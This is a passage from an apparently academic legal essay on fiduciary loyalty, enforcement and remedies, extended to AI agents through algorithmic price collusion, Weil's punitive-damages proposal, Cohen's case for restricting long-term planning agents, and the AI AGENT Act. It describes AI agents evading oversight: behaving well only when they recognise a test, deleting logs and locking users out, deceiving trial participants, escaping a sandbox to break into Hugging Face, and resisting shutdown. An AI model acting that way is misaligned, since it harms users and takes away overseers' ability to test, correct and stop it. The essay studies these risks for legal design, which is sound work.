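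During the debate over the bill, academic commentators questioned whether it limited the Court of Chancery's equitable powers, according to *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21* (2026). The earlier case law also supports a practical objection. If a controller's influence can compromise a committee or a vote, letting him choose between them allows him to pick whichever he expects to be easier.

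SB 21 is not a pure bright-line rule, because courts still have to judge good faith, disclosure and independence. A controller who is found to have hidden a material fact from the committee loses the protection of its approval. But a controller who discloses everything to a friendly committee may keep a very good bargain. The stockholders' best response is to show that a committee member had a material relationship with him. Like the beneficiary of Adams's trust, they have to find a link between people whose dealings look independent.

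### Can a general standard catch what the rules miss?

Sitkoff's answer to structuring is that the general duties of loyalty and care supplement fiduciary law's specific rules. If a fiduciary harms the principal in a way that no specific rule covers, the principal can rely on the general duties. In his view, the specific rules therefore save courts time without giving fiduciaries "a roadmap for strategic avoidance behavior". Paul, Weiss also used the word "roadmap", but in praise of SB 21.

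Sitkoff also says that once courts have seen a new trick, they develop a specific rule from the general duties. He uses the property scholar Carol Rose's terms, calling the general duties "mud" and the specific rule "crystal." Even if a principal consents to self-dealing, the fiduciary must still act in good faith and on objectively fair terms.

Henry Smith's *Equity as Meta-Law* (2021) builds a broader theory of opportunism on the same idea. Opportunism often consists of technically legal conduct that brings someone an unintended benefit and usually harms others more than it helps that person. Lawmakers can define fraud in advance and raise the penalty if it is hard to detect. They can't do this for opportunism because they don't know what form it will take, and closing nine out of ten loopholes may achieve nothing if everyone can use the tenth.

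Smith's solution is to keep ordinary law simple and general, and to use equity as a second system to intervene when someone misuses it. He calls this second system "meta-law", or law about law. He wants judges to look more closely when they see certain warning signs, such as the breach of a clear custom, bad faith, or a grossly lopsided result. If they corrected every result they disliked, the law would become unpredictable. Once a judge has seen enough of these signs, the person who stands to gain often has to justify the result.

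Smith treats some strict rules as harder to evade than others. He regards the ban on self-dealing by trustees as a broad prohibition, announced in advance, that bars them from even considering such deals. An evader needs a gap between specific prohibitions, and a ban on all conflicts of interest leaves fewer gaps than a list of forbidden transactions.

In the case of Adams and Brown, the warning signs would be the failure to advertise, the matching discounts and the short interval between the sales. A court could presume that the sales were connected and require the trustees to explain them, so the beneficiary would not have to prove what either man was thinking. A general standard would still bring back the inquiry into motive, but the presumption meets much of that objection because the trustees would have to supply the evidence.

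It doesn't help her find the second sale, though. In the earlier example of a trustee who sold land to his own company, the probability of effective enforcement was 0.3. Suppose the swap with Brown cuts the beneficiary's chance of discovery from 50% to 20%, because half the evidence is in another family's records, and the need to prove a bargain cuts her chance of suing and winning from 80% to 40%. Her chance of collecting is still 75%, so the probability of effective enforcement falls to 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.06, and the payment needed to deter Adams rises from about £667,000 to about £3.3 million. If Smith's presumption restored her chance of suing and winning to 80%, the probability would double to 0.12, and the necessary payment would fall to about £1.7 million.

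These figures are invented, but they show why structuring can be profitable even when a general standard backs up the rule. Adams can gain without defeating the standard if he moves the dispute from a rule that is cheap to enforce to a standard that is expensive to enforce. *Reliance* and SB 21 also show that the standard may not be available. The Supreme Court would not look past the form of Emerson's two-step sale, and Delaware's legislature has told judges to stop before they reach the question of fairness.

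The standard also burdens honest people with uncertainty. Ely, the executor in *Kilmer* who bought a property only because his colleagues insisted, would have welcomed a judge who looked at the whole story, but a director who has followed every step of an approved procedure might not. Smith's warning signs limit this uncertainty, but directors still can't be sure in advance how lopsided a result has to be to count against them.

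An AI agent would test the theory because bad faith may be very hard to establish when the agent's own explanations are unreliable. A court could still consider whether the agent broke with custom and whether the result was lopsided, since neither depends on those explanations. But the more the court relies on the result alone, the closer it comes to reviewing whether every purchase was a good one.

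### High prices without an agreement

A similar problem arises in competition law. Sellers who agree to keep prices high break the law almost everywhere, and courts in the United States treat price-fixing agreements as illegal without asking whether the prices were reasonable. But this strict rule applies only if a court finds that there was an agreement.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer simulated a market in which two firms sold competing products. Each firm had its own AI agent, running on OpenAI's language model GPT-4, which set the firm's price over 300 rounds. In every round, the agent received both firms' recent prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written in earlier rounds. The researchers told each agent to maximise its own firm's long-run profit. They did not tell the agents to collude and gave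 them no way to message each other.

Economists can calculate two benchmark prices for such a market. With the usual settings, each firm's cost is 1.00 per unit. Firms charge about 1.47 if they compete as theory predicts, and about 1.92 if they act together as a monopolist. Acting together raises each firm's profit by roughly half, at the customers' expense.

The agents settled on prices above the competitive level, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how far above. Each agent received one of two sets of instructions. Both stressed long-run profit, but one added a reminder that undercutting a competitor usually sells more units. Prices were higher without the reminder, often approaching the monopoly level. Agents without it also wrote more in their notes about avoiding price wars. A business owner could write either set of instructions without thinking of collusion.

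The experiment used a simple market with stable demand and identical agents. Jussi Keppo, Yuze Li and colleagues found in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) that high prices were harder to sustain when the agents differed in patience or in access to data, and when more firms competed. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one did not have the same effect. Real markets contain many such differences, so the first experiment probably overstates the danger in a typical market.

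Some evidence comes from outside the laboratory, though it concerns older kinds of pricing software. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark and colleagues studied German petrol stations in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024). Where two stations competed locally, profit margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted pricing algorithms. The researchers had to infer adoption from how the stations changed their prices. Still, if the software had only helped each station understand its customers, margins should also have risen when just one station used it.

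A court would struggle to find an agreement in the GPT-4 experiment. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act requires a contract, combination or conspiracy, and courts have long held that parallel prices alone do not prove one. Investigators normally look for meetings, messages or an exchange of promises. Here each owner gave a lawful instruction to a separate agent, which reacted to the prices it could see. The agents' notes might show that they avoided undercutting each other, but a human seller may lawfully do the same.

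Legislators can make a rule depend on something easier to observe. A 2025 California law targets pricing software that two or more businesses use and that draws on competitors' data. It forbids using such software as part of a conspiracy or coercing others to follow its prices. When there is no coercion, investigators still have to find evidence that the businesses agreed, rather than each choosing the software independently.

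The pricing agents were not disloyal, because they made money for the firms they served, at the customers' expense. But a similar pattern could harm an agent's own user. Suppose two providers of shopping agents each own a supplier. Each agent avoids its own provider's supplier, as a narrow conflict rule requires, and buys from the other provider's supplier at a high price. If training rewarded the agents for the income their providers earned, they might settle into this exchange without anyone proposing it, and each provider would profit from the other's users. Adams's beneficiary could at least try to prove that Adams expected a favour from Brown. These users might have no bargain to discover, so they would have to persuade a court to act on the pattern of purchases and the prices they paid.

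## What can a court do when a disloyal act cannot be reversed?

A beneficiary who has proved a conflict still needs a court that can recover what the trustee took. In the land sale, this is easy if she sues quickly, because the company still owns the land and the trust still has the money. A few years later, the company may no longer own the land, and the trust may no longer have the money.

### How rescission works and what blocks it

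The sale stands unless the beneficiary cancels it, and she may lose the right to cancel if she learns the truth and then acts as though she accepts the deal. If she cancels, each side returns what it received, and the court adjusts for what has happened since the sale. If the company collected £40,000 in rent and spent £60,000 on an access road that made the land more valuable, the trust would owe it another £20,000, leaving interest aside.

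Courts of equity can cancel a sale even when they cannot return both sides exactly to where they started. In *Erlanger v New Sombrero Phosphate* (1878), a syndicate bought the lease of a Caribbean island for £55,000 and sold it for £110,000, through a nominee, to a company it had just set up. The company had mined some of the island's phosphate by the time it sued. The House of Lords still cancelled the sale, and the company handed back the island and accounted for its profits from the mine.

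Some changes are too great for adjustments like these. The Delaware Supreme Court described several in *In re Tesla, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2025), a dispute over Elon Musk's pay. After a merger, for example, taxes, accounting changes and reorganisations may make it impossible to "unscramble the eggs". In an earlier Delaware case, *Ravenswood v. Winmill*, a company could not cancel its officers' stock options because it could not afford to refund what the officers had paid for them. The beneficiary could face the same problem if the trust had spent the £1.0 million on her school fees and could not borrow against the land.

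Delay is another obstacle. One Delaware judge thought it impossible to cancel a complex property deal fairly after more than four years. Courts usually give delay less weight when the fiduciary caused it by hiding the truth, but the land may still be transferred to someone else in the meantime.

Suppose the company resells the land to a housebuilder that pays full price and has no reason to suspect the trustee. Under equity's traditional rule, the housebuilder keeps the land, because the beneficiary's right to cancel the first sale does not bind someone who bought in good faith without notice of it. A friend who received the land as a gift could not rely on that rule.

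### After the land has gone

The beneficiary can then ask for money, and the amount depends on how the court measures it. Suppose the housebuilder paid £1.5 million and the land is worth £1.7 million by the time of the trial. Compensation for the trust's loss on the day of the first sale would be £200,000. An account of profits would recover the company's £500,000 profit. If the court instead matched what cancellation would have given her, she would receive £700,000, which is the land's value at trial less the price the trust has kept.

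Delaware judges call this last measure rescissory damages. They have been very reluctant to award such damages, often because claimants lacked the evidence. But the Delaware Supreme Court has suggested that rescissory damages are the preferred remedy when a conflicted deal was unfair and cannot be undone.

A money award is worth only what the trustee can pay. Tracing can give the beneficiary better protection, because it lets her follow the value of her property into whatever it was exchanged for and claim that instead. Suppose the company passes its £500,000 profit to the trustee, who buys a flat for £300,000 and spends the rest on holidays. She can claim the flat, including any rise in its value, ahead of his other creditors. The £200,000 spent on holidays left nothing to claim, so she is an ordinary creditor for that amount. If he is bankrupt and his creditors receive 10p in the pound,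 she gets £20,000 of it.

Tracing can reach unexpected assets, such as a life insurance payout. In *Foskett v McKeown* (2000), Mr Murphy held money for people buying plots of land in Portugal and used some of it to pay at least two of the five annual premiums on his life insurance. When he died, the insurer paid out £1 million. By three votes to two, the House of Lords gave the buyers a share of the payout in proportion to the premiums their money had paid. That share was worth far more than those premiums.

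A freezing order can stop a defendant from spending or moving his assets before the trial. An English claimant must show a good arguable case and a real risk that he will spend or move them, and she can apply without warning him. A bank that knows about the order can be in contempt of court if it helps him break it. The claimant normally has to promise to compensate the defendant if the court later decides it should not have made the order, which may put off a beneficiary with little money.

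American federal courts have less power to freeze assets before judgment. In *Grupo Mexicano v. Alliance Bond Fund* (1999), the US Supreme Court held by five votes to four that federal courts cannot freeze a defendant's unrelated assets just to protect a future award of damages. The decision did not rule out freezes that support claims in equity, such as a claim to traced property.

A freezing order helps only someone who has already discovered the breach and can reach a judge before the money is moved. In the earlier example, where a winning beneficiary had a 75% chance of collecting, an order that made collection certain would raise the probability of effective enforcement only from 30% to 40%.

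She may also be able to sue people who helped the trustee, as the hotel company sued Mr Stevens.

### Six years of work at Tesla

The Tesla case shows that rescission can fail even when the disputed deal is public. In 2018 Tesla's board approved a twelve-stage pay plan for Musk, its chief executive. At each stage, Musk earned options over 1% of the company's shares if Tesla met one target for stock market value and another for revenue or earnings. The market value targets rose from $100 billion to $650 billion in steps of $50 billion. According to the law firm Dechert, the plan reached a maximum value of $55.8 billion.

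Richard Tornetta, a stockholder, sued less than three months after the stockholders approved the plan. In January 2024 Chancellor Kathleen McCormick of the Delaware Court of Chancery ruled for him in *Tornetta v. Musk*. She found that Musk, with 21.9% of the votes, had controlled the negotiations over his own pay. He had set the pace of the talks, and she saw no evidence that the board had bargained hard over the plan's size. Tesla had also failed to tell stockholders about some directors' conflicts. The directors failed to prove that the plan was fair, though the loyalty rule was not strict, because such proof would have been a defense.

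McCormick cancelled the whole plan. Musk had not exercised any of the options, no outsider had acquired rights in them, and she thought the plan was simple enough to unwind. She did not accept that cancellation would leave him unpaid, because the shares he already owned had gained tens of billions of dollars in value. Tesla's stockholders voted for the plan again in June 2024, this time with her opinion available to them, but in December she refused to change her decision.

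A year later, the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously reversed the order. The justices had "varying views" on whether Musk and the directors had broken their duties, so they decided only the question of remedy. They gave three reasons:

- Rescission has to restore both sides, at least substantially. Musk could not get back six years of work, and cancellation would have left him with no pay for it.
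- The rise in the value of his existing shares did not count as pay, because Tesla had not promised him those gains in exchange for the work he did under the 2018 plan.
- McCormick had faulted the directors for not proposing a smaller package. But Tornetta was asking for the remedy, so he had to prove that he was entitled to it.

The court restored the plan and awarded $1 in nominal damages, which recognize a breach without compensating for it. It also replaced a $345 million fee for Tornetta's lawyers with one equal to four times the value of their recorded work, a total Tesla had put at $54.5 million.

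Bloomberg Law's *Denying Elon Musk’s $56 Billion Pay Deal Is an Atypical Remedy* (2024) had already criticized cancellation as too drastic, pointing out that Musk had performed his side of the bargain. But he performed most of it while the lawsuit was going on. By the end of June 2022, before the trial began that November, he had met every target for Tesla's market value and all but one of the others he needed. The plan became harder to reverse each year despite the publicity, and only an early order suspending it could have prevented that.

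Tornetta's choice of remedy also mattered, because by the end he was asking only for rescission. The justices pointed out that disgorgement, unlike rescission, does not require a court to restore both sides to their original positions. In *Valeant v. Jerney* (2007), the Court of Chancery had used disgorgement to take back an entire $3 million bonus. In another case, the court had taken disloyal fiduciaries' profits but allowed them reasonable pay for eleven years of service.

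English judges have combined the two approaches. In *O'Sullivan v Management Agency* (1985), the Court of Appeal set aside contracts between the singer Gilbert O'Sullivan and his manager's companies, although both sides had already performed them. The companies had to account for their profits, less an allowance for their skill and work. To make a similar order in the Tesla case, the court would have needed evidence of what Musk's work was worth, which Tornetta had not provided. The $1 award is therefore weaker evidence of limits on a court's powers than it might seem.

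### Three kinds of irreversibility

An act can be irreversible in three ways, which affect a strict loyalty rule very differently. In the first, the asset has gone but money can make up for it, as with the resold land. The trustee gains nothing by reselling it if he will have to hand over the £500,000, and the beneficiary still does not have to prove his motive. The rule works almost as well as before the resale, provided she asks for the right remedy and he can pay.

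In the second case, the harm is more than the wrongdoer can pay. Suppose a trustee with £2 million of his own lends a £300 million trust fund to his failing business, which collapses. Under a strict rule, the beneficiaries can easily prove the breach, and a court can order him to restore the whole fund, but they will get only about £2 million. A loss of £3 million would cost him as much as a loss of £300 million, so the threat of liability gives him no reason to prefer the smaller one.

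Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, makes this point about AI companies in an essay for Noema. If an AI system killed a million people, the damages would bankrupt the company that made it and exceed any plausible insurance. Once a company expects bankruptcy, further harm does not affect its finances.

In the third case, the act stops the claimant from suing, destroys the evidence or leaves the court unable to act. A trustee might destroy the only records of a sale, or leave the beneficiary too poor to sue. An AI agent with control of a user's accounts might delete its logs and lock the user out. The legal system has some answers to ordinary versions of this. A court can infer that destroyed documents would have hurt the person who destroyed them, and a lawyer may take a poor client's case for a share of the winnings.

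Courts can also rely on most defendants to obey them. After McCormick cancelled Musk's pay plan, Tesla proposed to move its legal home to Texas, and Tornetta filed four emergency motions because he feared the company would use the move to escape her judgment. Tesla assured her that the move would not affect its existing liabilities, and she accepted this. She kept her power over the case because Tesla was a company with lawyers, assets and a reason to keep its word to a judge.

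An agent that had seized control of power grids or communications might have none of these. In the deterrence condition, the seizure itself would push the probability of effective enforcement towards zero, and no penalty could be large enough to compensate for that. Nobody would be in a position to prove the breach, even though a strict rule would make it easy to prove.

A loss that money could repair can become irreparable in practice, for example if the trustee spends the £500,000 and has nothing else. The strict rule therefore remains effective only where money can repair the loss, and only while the wrongdoer can still pay.

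### When should the law act in advance?

Economists have studied the same problem in accident law, where the state can either make people pay for the harm they cause or regulate them beforehand. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four considerations that should determine the choice between the two.

Liability usually makes better use of knowledge about risks than regulation does. If the people carrying on an activity understand its risks better than officials do, they can choose the right precautions once they know they will pay for any harm. Liability is also usually cheaper to administer, because a court acts only when something has gone wrong, while a regulator has to check everyone. Regulation becomes more attractive if the people responsible could not pay for the harm, or if they would probably never be sued because, for example, the harm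 might take years to appear or victims might not know who caused it.

Shavell thought the law broadly followed this pattern, leaving ordinary accidents mainly to liability and directly regulating serious dangers to health and the environment. His companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), showed that either approach could be better, because regulators lack knowledge and the threat of liability is too weak when people can avoid suit or cannot pay. He found that using both together is generally best.

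Liability after the fact suits most sales by trustees better than regulation in advance. A trustee knows more about one plot of land than any official could, he can often afford to pay for the loss, and checking every sale would be expensive. But a man with £2 million who lends out a £300 million fund could not repay a large loss, and many countries regulate the managers of large funds in advance.

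The case for acting early is also stronger for disloyalty than for the accidents in Shavell's analysis, because a disloyal agent can choose the act that is hardest to detect or reverse. The agent's chance of escaping suit therefore depends partly on the agent's own plans, whereas a careless factory owner does not usually choose an accident for its low risk of a lawsuit.

### Charging for a catastrophe in smaller cases

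Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. He would extend liability to these harms by making companies pay for the risk before a catastrophe happens, through punitive damages in smaller cases that reach court.

*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug and has trouble finding volunteers. Instead of telling its human supervisors, the system deceives or coerces people into taking part, and some of them become ill and sue. The same tendency in a more capable system might have caused a disaster. If the company took a one-in-a-million risk of human extinction by training and releasing the system, Weil would have it pay a millionth of the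 value of that loss, spread across the cases that arose from the system's failures.

His formula for the punitive damages in one case is:

punitive award = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

N is the expected harm that no court could make the company pay for. CP is this claimant's ordinary compensation, and CT is the total compensation the company could expect to pay for the system's harms. EP measures how closely the claimant's injury is linked to the risk of catastrophe. If precautions that halve the risk of this kind of injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, EP is 1; if they cut the risk of catastrophe by only 10%, EP is 0.2. EA is the average of this measure across all the harms that courts can compensate.

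Suppose N is $2 billion and the claimant suffered $1 million of the $20 million in ordinary harm. If her injury is as closely linked to the catastrophe as the average, her punitive award is a twentieth of N, or $100 million. If it is half as closely linked, the award is $50 million.

Ordinary punitive damages can make up for wrongs that nobody discovers. Weil's version would also charge for harm that has not happened and that nobody could sue over if it did. A company that reduced the risk of catastrophe would pay less even if the number of ordinary injuries stayed the same, an incentive that ordinary liability cannot provide.

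The first difficulty is estimating N. Weil suggests that specialists test an AI system for each way it might cause a catastrophe, estimating whether it could do so and how likely it would be to try. The jury would rely only on what a reasonable person could have known when the company trained or released the system. Weil accepts that there may be no single correct figure. The tests would also be misleading if a system behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested.

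*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) warns that such awards would be an unprecedented use of punitive damages and might be large enough to violate the US Constitution's guarantee of due process. In the example above, the award is 100 times the claimant's compensation, while the US Supreme Court has said that few awards of even ten times would be valid. The paper also questions whether lawyers could easily find smaller harms linked to the catastrophe, and whether such an indirect signal would make companies more careful.

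The awards might also be too large for companies to pay. If extinction cost 8 billion lives and a court valued each at $10 million, the award for a one-in-a-million risk would be $80 billion, without counting future generations. A few companies could pay that, but many could not, which is the problem the proposal was meant to solve.

In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agrees that companies might try to eliminate the small failures that act as warnings without doing much about the larger danger. His formula discourages this up to a point, because total punitive damages stay the same as long as any compensable harm remains. But a company that eliminated every such harm would pay nothing. He wants courts to weigh heavily how closely each injury is linked to the catastrophe. On the Institute for Law & AI's website, he concedes that liability deals poorly with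 these risks if warnings are unlikely in the first place.

Weil would add compulsory insurance to support the scheme. A Harvard College (2026) notice for one of his talks describes insurance requirements that increase with a system's potentially dangerous capabilities. An insurer might then demand precautions before covering a company. But *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) argues that insurers will almost certainly exclude catastrophes if the law lets them, so the requirement would have to name those risks.

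Governments can also cover losses that private insurers will not. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes a scheme for American nuclear power plants in which private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of an accident, the nuclear industry collectively covers about $13 billion more, and the government covers the rest. A similar scheme for AI could pay victims when the company responsible is bankrupt. It would not by itself make the company more careful, but the government could require security measures in return for coverage, which would be a form of regulation before harm occurs.

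Other scholars give liability a smaller role. Weil's *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) replies to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who think liability should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil's scheme looks most useful for harms that would bankrupt a company but are likely to follow smaller failures. If an agent's first serious failure could also disable the people who would sue, courts might have no smaller case in which to charge for that risk.

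### Agents that nobody can safely test

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, therefore propose restricting whether some AI systems can be built. They focus on reinforcement learning, which trains a system to choose actions that earn a numerical reward. If such a system plans far better than people over long periods, and its operators may withhold its reward, it has a strong incentive to remove them from the process, given the opportunity. The paper argues that the same incentive arises for long-term planning agents more generally, meaning systems designed to prefer plans they expect to serve a goal better over a long period.

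Testing would normally show whether a system had this tendency. But an agent can prove that it would decline a chance to escape control only if it gets one, and if it takes a real chance, the test itself causes the disaster. Testers could offer a fake chance instead, but an agent that recognised the test would behave well, like the saboteur in the earlier purchasing example. Testers could therefore run successful tests for years on agents that could not recognise them and still learn little about the first agent that could. Michael Cohen, the lead author, explains this problem in an interview for the Center for AI Policy's podcast.

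The paper concludes that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them. Cohen proposes that legislators write the definition into law, use measurable proxies for capability, and relax the restriction when researchers can show that such agents are safe.

The argument depends on an agent being capable enough to recognize the tests and take control. Cohen accepts that fitting his definition does not by itself make an agent dangerous, and that some long-term planning agents would be harmless or even "magnificent". A ban based on rough proxies would block some of these harmless agents too. It would also be a poor response to an agent that can do no worse than overpay for office supplies, since its user can sue and its provider can refund the money.

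Shavell's point about knowledge seems to count against the proposal, because developers know more about their systems than officials do. But if Cohen is right about testing, developers don't know whether the most capable agents are safe either, so leaving the decision to them loses much of its usual advantage. Cohen has suggested a design that might avoid the danger, in which the agent works in a sealed room and maximizes only the reward it receives before the door opens. Many businesses would find such an agent awkward to use, because it could not deal with the outside world quickly or often.

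## Whom does the sanction reach when the agent is an AI system?

A trustee who makes a disloyal choice also pays for it. An AI agent can make a disloyal choice of supplier or hotel, but it owns nothing, so only a person or a company can pay.

How much it matters whom the sanction reaches depends on where the disloyalty came from. It may come from the provider's commercial interest, such as a commission for steering a purchase, or from an aim that the model acquired in training and that nobody intended or profits from. People often call both conflicts of interest, but a strict loyalty rule works well on the commission and badly on the acquired aim.

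### One booking agent, two conflicts

Suppose a user asks a travel-booking agent for a quiet hotel near a conference for three nights. A suitable hotel charges $200 a night. The agent books a similar one at $240, so she pays $120 more than she needed to.

The more expensive hotel pays the agent's provider a 10% commission, or $72, and the provider hasn't told her. The provider has both the conflict of interest, because it earns money only if she stays at that hotel, and the profit. Apart from the software, it is in the same position as the firm that took a secret commission on the Monte Carlo hotel. If the provider owed the user a fiduciary duty, the no-profit rule would let her claim the commission without proving that the hotel was a poor choice.

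She also wouldn't have to prove why the agent chose the hotel. Engineers may have told the agent to favour partner hotels, training may have rewarded bookings that earned revenue, or the agent may have chosen the hotel for its reviews. A court can ignore these reasons because the rule applies to a payment that should appear in two companies' accounts.

Now suppose the provider takes no commissions, but during training it scored the agent on how many bookings users kept. The agent came to choose non-refundable rooms more often, because people seldom cancel them. It books the user a non-refundable room for $600, although she said her plans might change and a refundable one cost only $10 more. When the organisers move the conference, she loses the $600.

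Her interests conflict here with a preference that nobody chose. The hotel charged its normal price and didn't know about the preference. The provider earned only its usual subscription fee, and the agent has no bank account, so a court applying a no-profit rule would have nothing to seize. Only the provider could plausibly pay her, and that payment would compensate her for a loss rather than hand over a gain.

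The strict rule also lacks the provable conflict of interest that would trigger it. In the land sale, the beneficiary could prove that the trustee owned the buyer. But no register lists the preferences a model learned in training, and a single bad booking looks the same whether it came from a learned preference or a mistake. The user would have to show that the agent chose badly, which is the kind of dispute a strict rule exists to avoid.

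The same difficulty arises when an agent has worse aims. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) recounts that in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The break-in was apparently related to the evaluation the agents were taking. It damaged Hugging Face, but a court would have found no profit in the agents' hands.

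Some cases combine the two conflicts. If a provider trains an agent on the revenue it brings in, the agent may start favoring partner hotels even though no engineer asked for this. The no-profit rule can still cover that case, because the provider receives the commissions.

### Making the provider the fiduciary

Providers of AI agents have plenty of opportunity to steer users. In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation*, Goodman (2026) observes that platforms control what people see through recommendation algorithms and could use agents to control what they do. Amazon's shopping agent, for instance, uses a customer's purchase history to recommend and buy products. According to *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), Amazon doesn't tell users how the agent weighs Amazon's own products against the alternatives.

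A policy brief from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI proposes a duty of loyalty for the companies that train the model behind an agent and those that offer the agent to users. The duty would not fall on the software, because it is not a legal person and has no assets to pay a judgment.

They think courts are unlikely to create this duty. Agency law requires the principal to control the agent's actions, and a user doesn't control her provider in that way. They therefore want Congress to legislate, using American pension law as a model. Under a 1974 statute, a company that deals with a pension plan is a fiduciary only to the extent that it performs certain functions. Similarly, a provider would owe loyalty only when its agent acted on a user's authority, and only within the task she had delegated. The duty would apply first in health care and finance.

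The duty would contain at least four obligations:

- The provider must disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent's choices.
- It must not let the agent steer users towards its own products or partners in ways that materially undermine their interests.
- It must use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless she gives informed consent to something else.
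- It must get her approval before the agent takes certain high-stakes actions.

The obligation about data is strict. Genasci Smith and colleagues compare it to the rule against a lawyer trading shares on a client's confidential information, which the lawyer breaks even if the client loses nothing. The obligation about steering is looser, because the user would have to show that the $240 hotel materially undermined her interests, and the provider could reply that it was quieter or closer to the conference. A traditional no-profit rule would avoid this argument. Steering is also where a strict rule would be easiest to apply, because an investigator can check for a commission.

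They think disclosure alone wouldn't be enough, because the user may never see the options the agent rejected. They also doubt that private lawsuits would discipline providers, since steering is designed to be invisible to users and each user usually loses little. A provider that steers 100,000 bookings a year at $72 each makes $7.2 million, but hardly anyone who lost $120 would hire a lawyer to recover it. American users can sometimes combine small claims in a class action, though many online contracts require them to arbitrate individually. Either way, somebody first has to discover the commissions. The brief proposes involving regulators, with registered agent identities and compulsory incident reports.

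### The AI AGENT Act

The *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, a discussion draft that US Senator Mark Warner's office published in June 2026, would give regulators some of this work. It would let users of online platforms with more than 50 million American customers appoint an AI agent to shop or manage their accounts there. The agent's provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law.

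Under the draft, an agent must not benefit itself to the user's detriment, cause her reasonably foreseeable harm, or depart from her directions or reasonable expectations. It must act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person and keep real-time records that she can see. It may not sell her data or use it for advertising.

Read literally, the draft's ban on benefiting the agent misses a commission that goes to the provider, because the draft defines the agent as software. The other two prohibitions would probably cover an overpriced hotel. But if the hotel was worth its price, the user would have a weaker case than under the no-profit rule, because the draft does not separately forbid undisclosed commissions. The wording may reflect Warner's view of the duty. In a statement from his office earlier that month, he said that AI agents themselves "should owe a duty of loyalty to the principal".

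The draft is stricter than trust law in one respect, because even a user's informed consent cannot waive the duties. A provider could not avoid them by putting a waiver in its terms of service, although what the user agreed to might still affect what she could reasonably expect.

Enforcement falls mainly on the provider, which must take reasonable measures to make its agents comply and is responsible for a pattern of violations by any of them. The FTC could remove the provider from the register, which would cut its agents off from the platforms. The FTC could also seek fines, and it would have to count each affected user as a separate violation. In the hotel example, if each of the 100,000 steered bookings involved a different user, a fine of $720 per booking would total $72 million. That is ten times the provider's gain, so it would deter if the probability of effective enforcement were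 at least 0.1. Users could complain to the FTC, but the draft gives them no right to sue, so enforcement depends heavily on the FTC noticing violations.

Warner's draft also deals with the second conflict better than a no-profit rule does. Thousands of non-refundable bookings for people who had asked for flexibility would show a pattern of going against users' directions, and the FTC would not have to find a profit. A single disastrous act by an agent would be harder to fit under these provisions.

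Warner formally introduced the bill on 21 July 2026 as S. 5051, and Davis Wright Tremaine describes it as pending before the Senate Commerce Committee. The firm notes that the bill does not settle who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its authority, for example when a user asks for "a good hotel in New York" and the agent books one that is far more expensive than the user expected. In *'I'm not a doomer'*, a September 2026 Reuters interview, Warner said of AI legislation in general that Congress could probably pass only "a set of safety protocols" before a new Congress takes over in January. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so he may have to introduce this one again.

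### Can a penalty influence software?

The Stanford proposal and the bill both direct sanctions at companies. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) gives the most thorough account of why sanctions may not work on the agents themselves. Noam Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, asks what would happen if a principal tried the usual ways of controlling a human agent (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) on an AI system.

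Incentives, such as an estate agent's commission, rely on the agent's self-interest. Kolt finds only limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue anything like self-interest. He draws on *Remedies for Robots* (2019), in which the law professor Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey observed that robots "don't necessarily care about money". They argue that a robot maximises whatever its programmers told it to maximise, so a legal penalty deters it only if its program factors in the penalty.

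Suppose the booking agent's training gave it 1 point for every booking a user kept and nothing for a cancelled one. A court then fines the provider $1 million. The fine alone doesn't change the agent's choices, because a non-refundable room still earns 1 point. But it may change them indirectly if it leads the provider's engineers to retrain the agent with a 5-point deduction whenever a user complains that she couldn't cancel.

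Lemley and Casey wrote before language models could carry out tasks like this. A current agent can read about a fine and may take it into account without being programmed to. Whether it does depends on what its training happened to produce. The agent that made the bookings would also probably be out of use by the time a court gave judgment. The *Rukhadze* litigation ended about fourteen years after the three men left their firm, whereas a provider may replace a model within a year or two.

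AI agents are hard to monitor because they act quickly and their work is difficult to judge. Kolt cites the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, who find it somewhat circular to ask people to check systems built to outperform people. Other AI systems could check the agents, but they might have the same faults. Kolt also suggests presuming that an agent was disloyal unless it can explain how its actions served the user. This would help more against a provider that has to produce its commission agreements than against a model pursuing its own aim, because, as Kolt acknowledges, the agent's explanation may be unreliable.

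A principal can enforce an agent's duties by dismissing the agent, seeking legal penalties, or relying on stigma and loss of reputation. Fines, prison and disgrace deter only offenders who value money, freedom and other people's good opinion, and Kolt sees no reason to expect AI agents to value these by default. Dismissal may be expensive if a business depends on the agent, and some agents may resist being shut down.

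Dismissal, unlike the other sanctions, can protect a principal even if it deters nobody, a possibility that Kolt's analysis leaves open. A user who revokes the booking agent's access to her credit card prevents the next bad booking, whatever the agent cares about. Revoking access does not recover her $600, however, and a hotel that sold the room in good faith will usually be entitled to keep the money.

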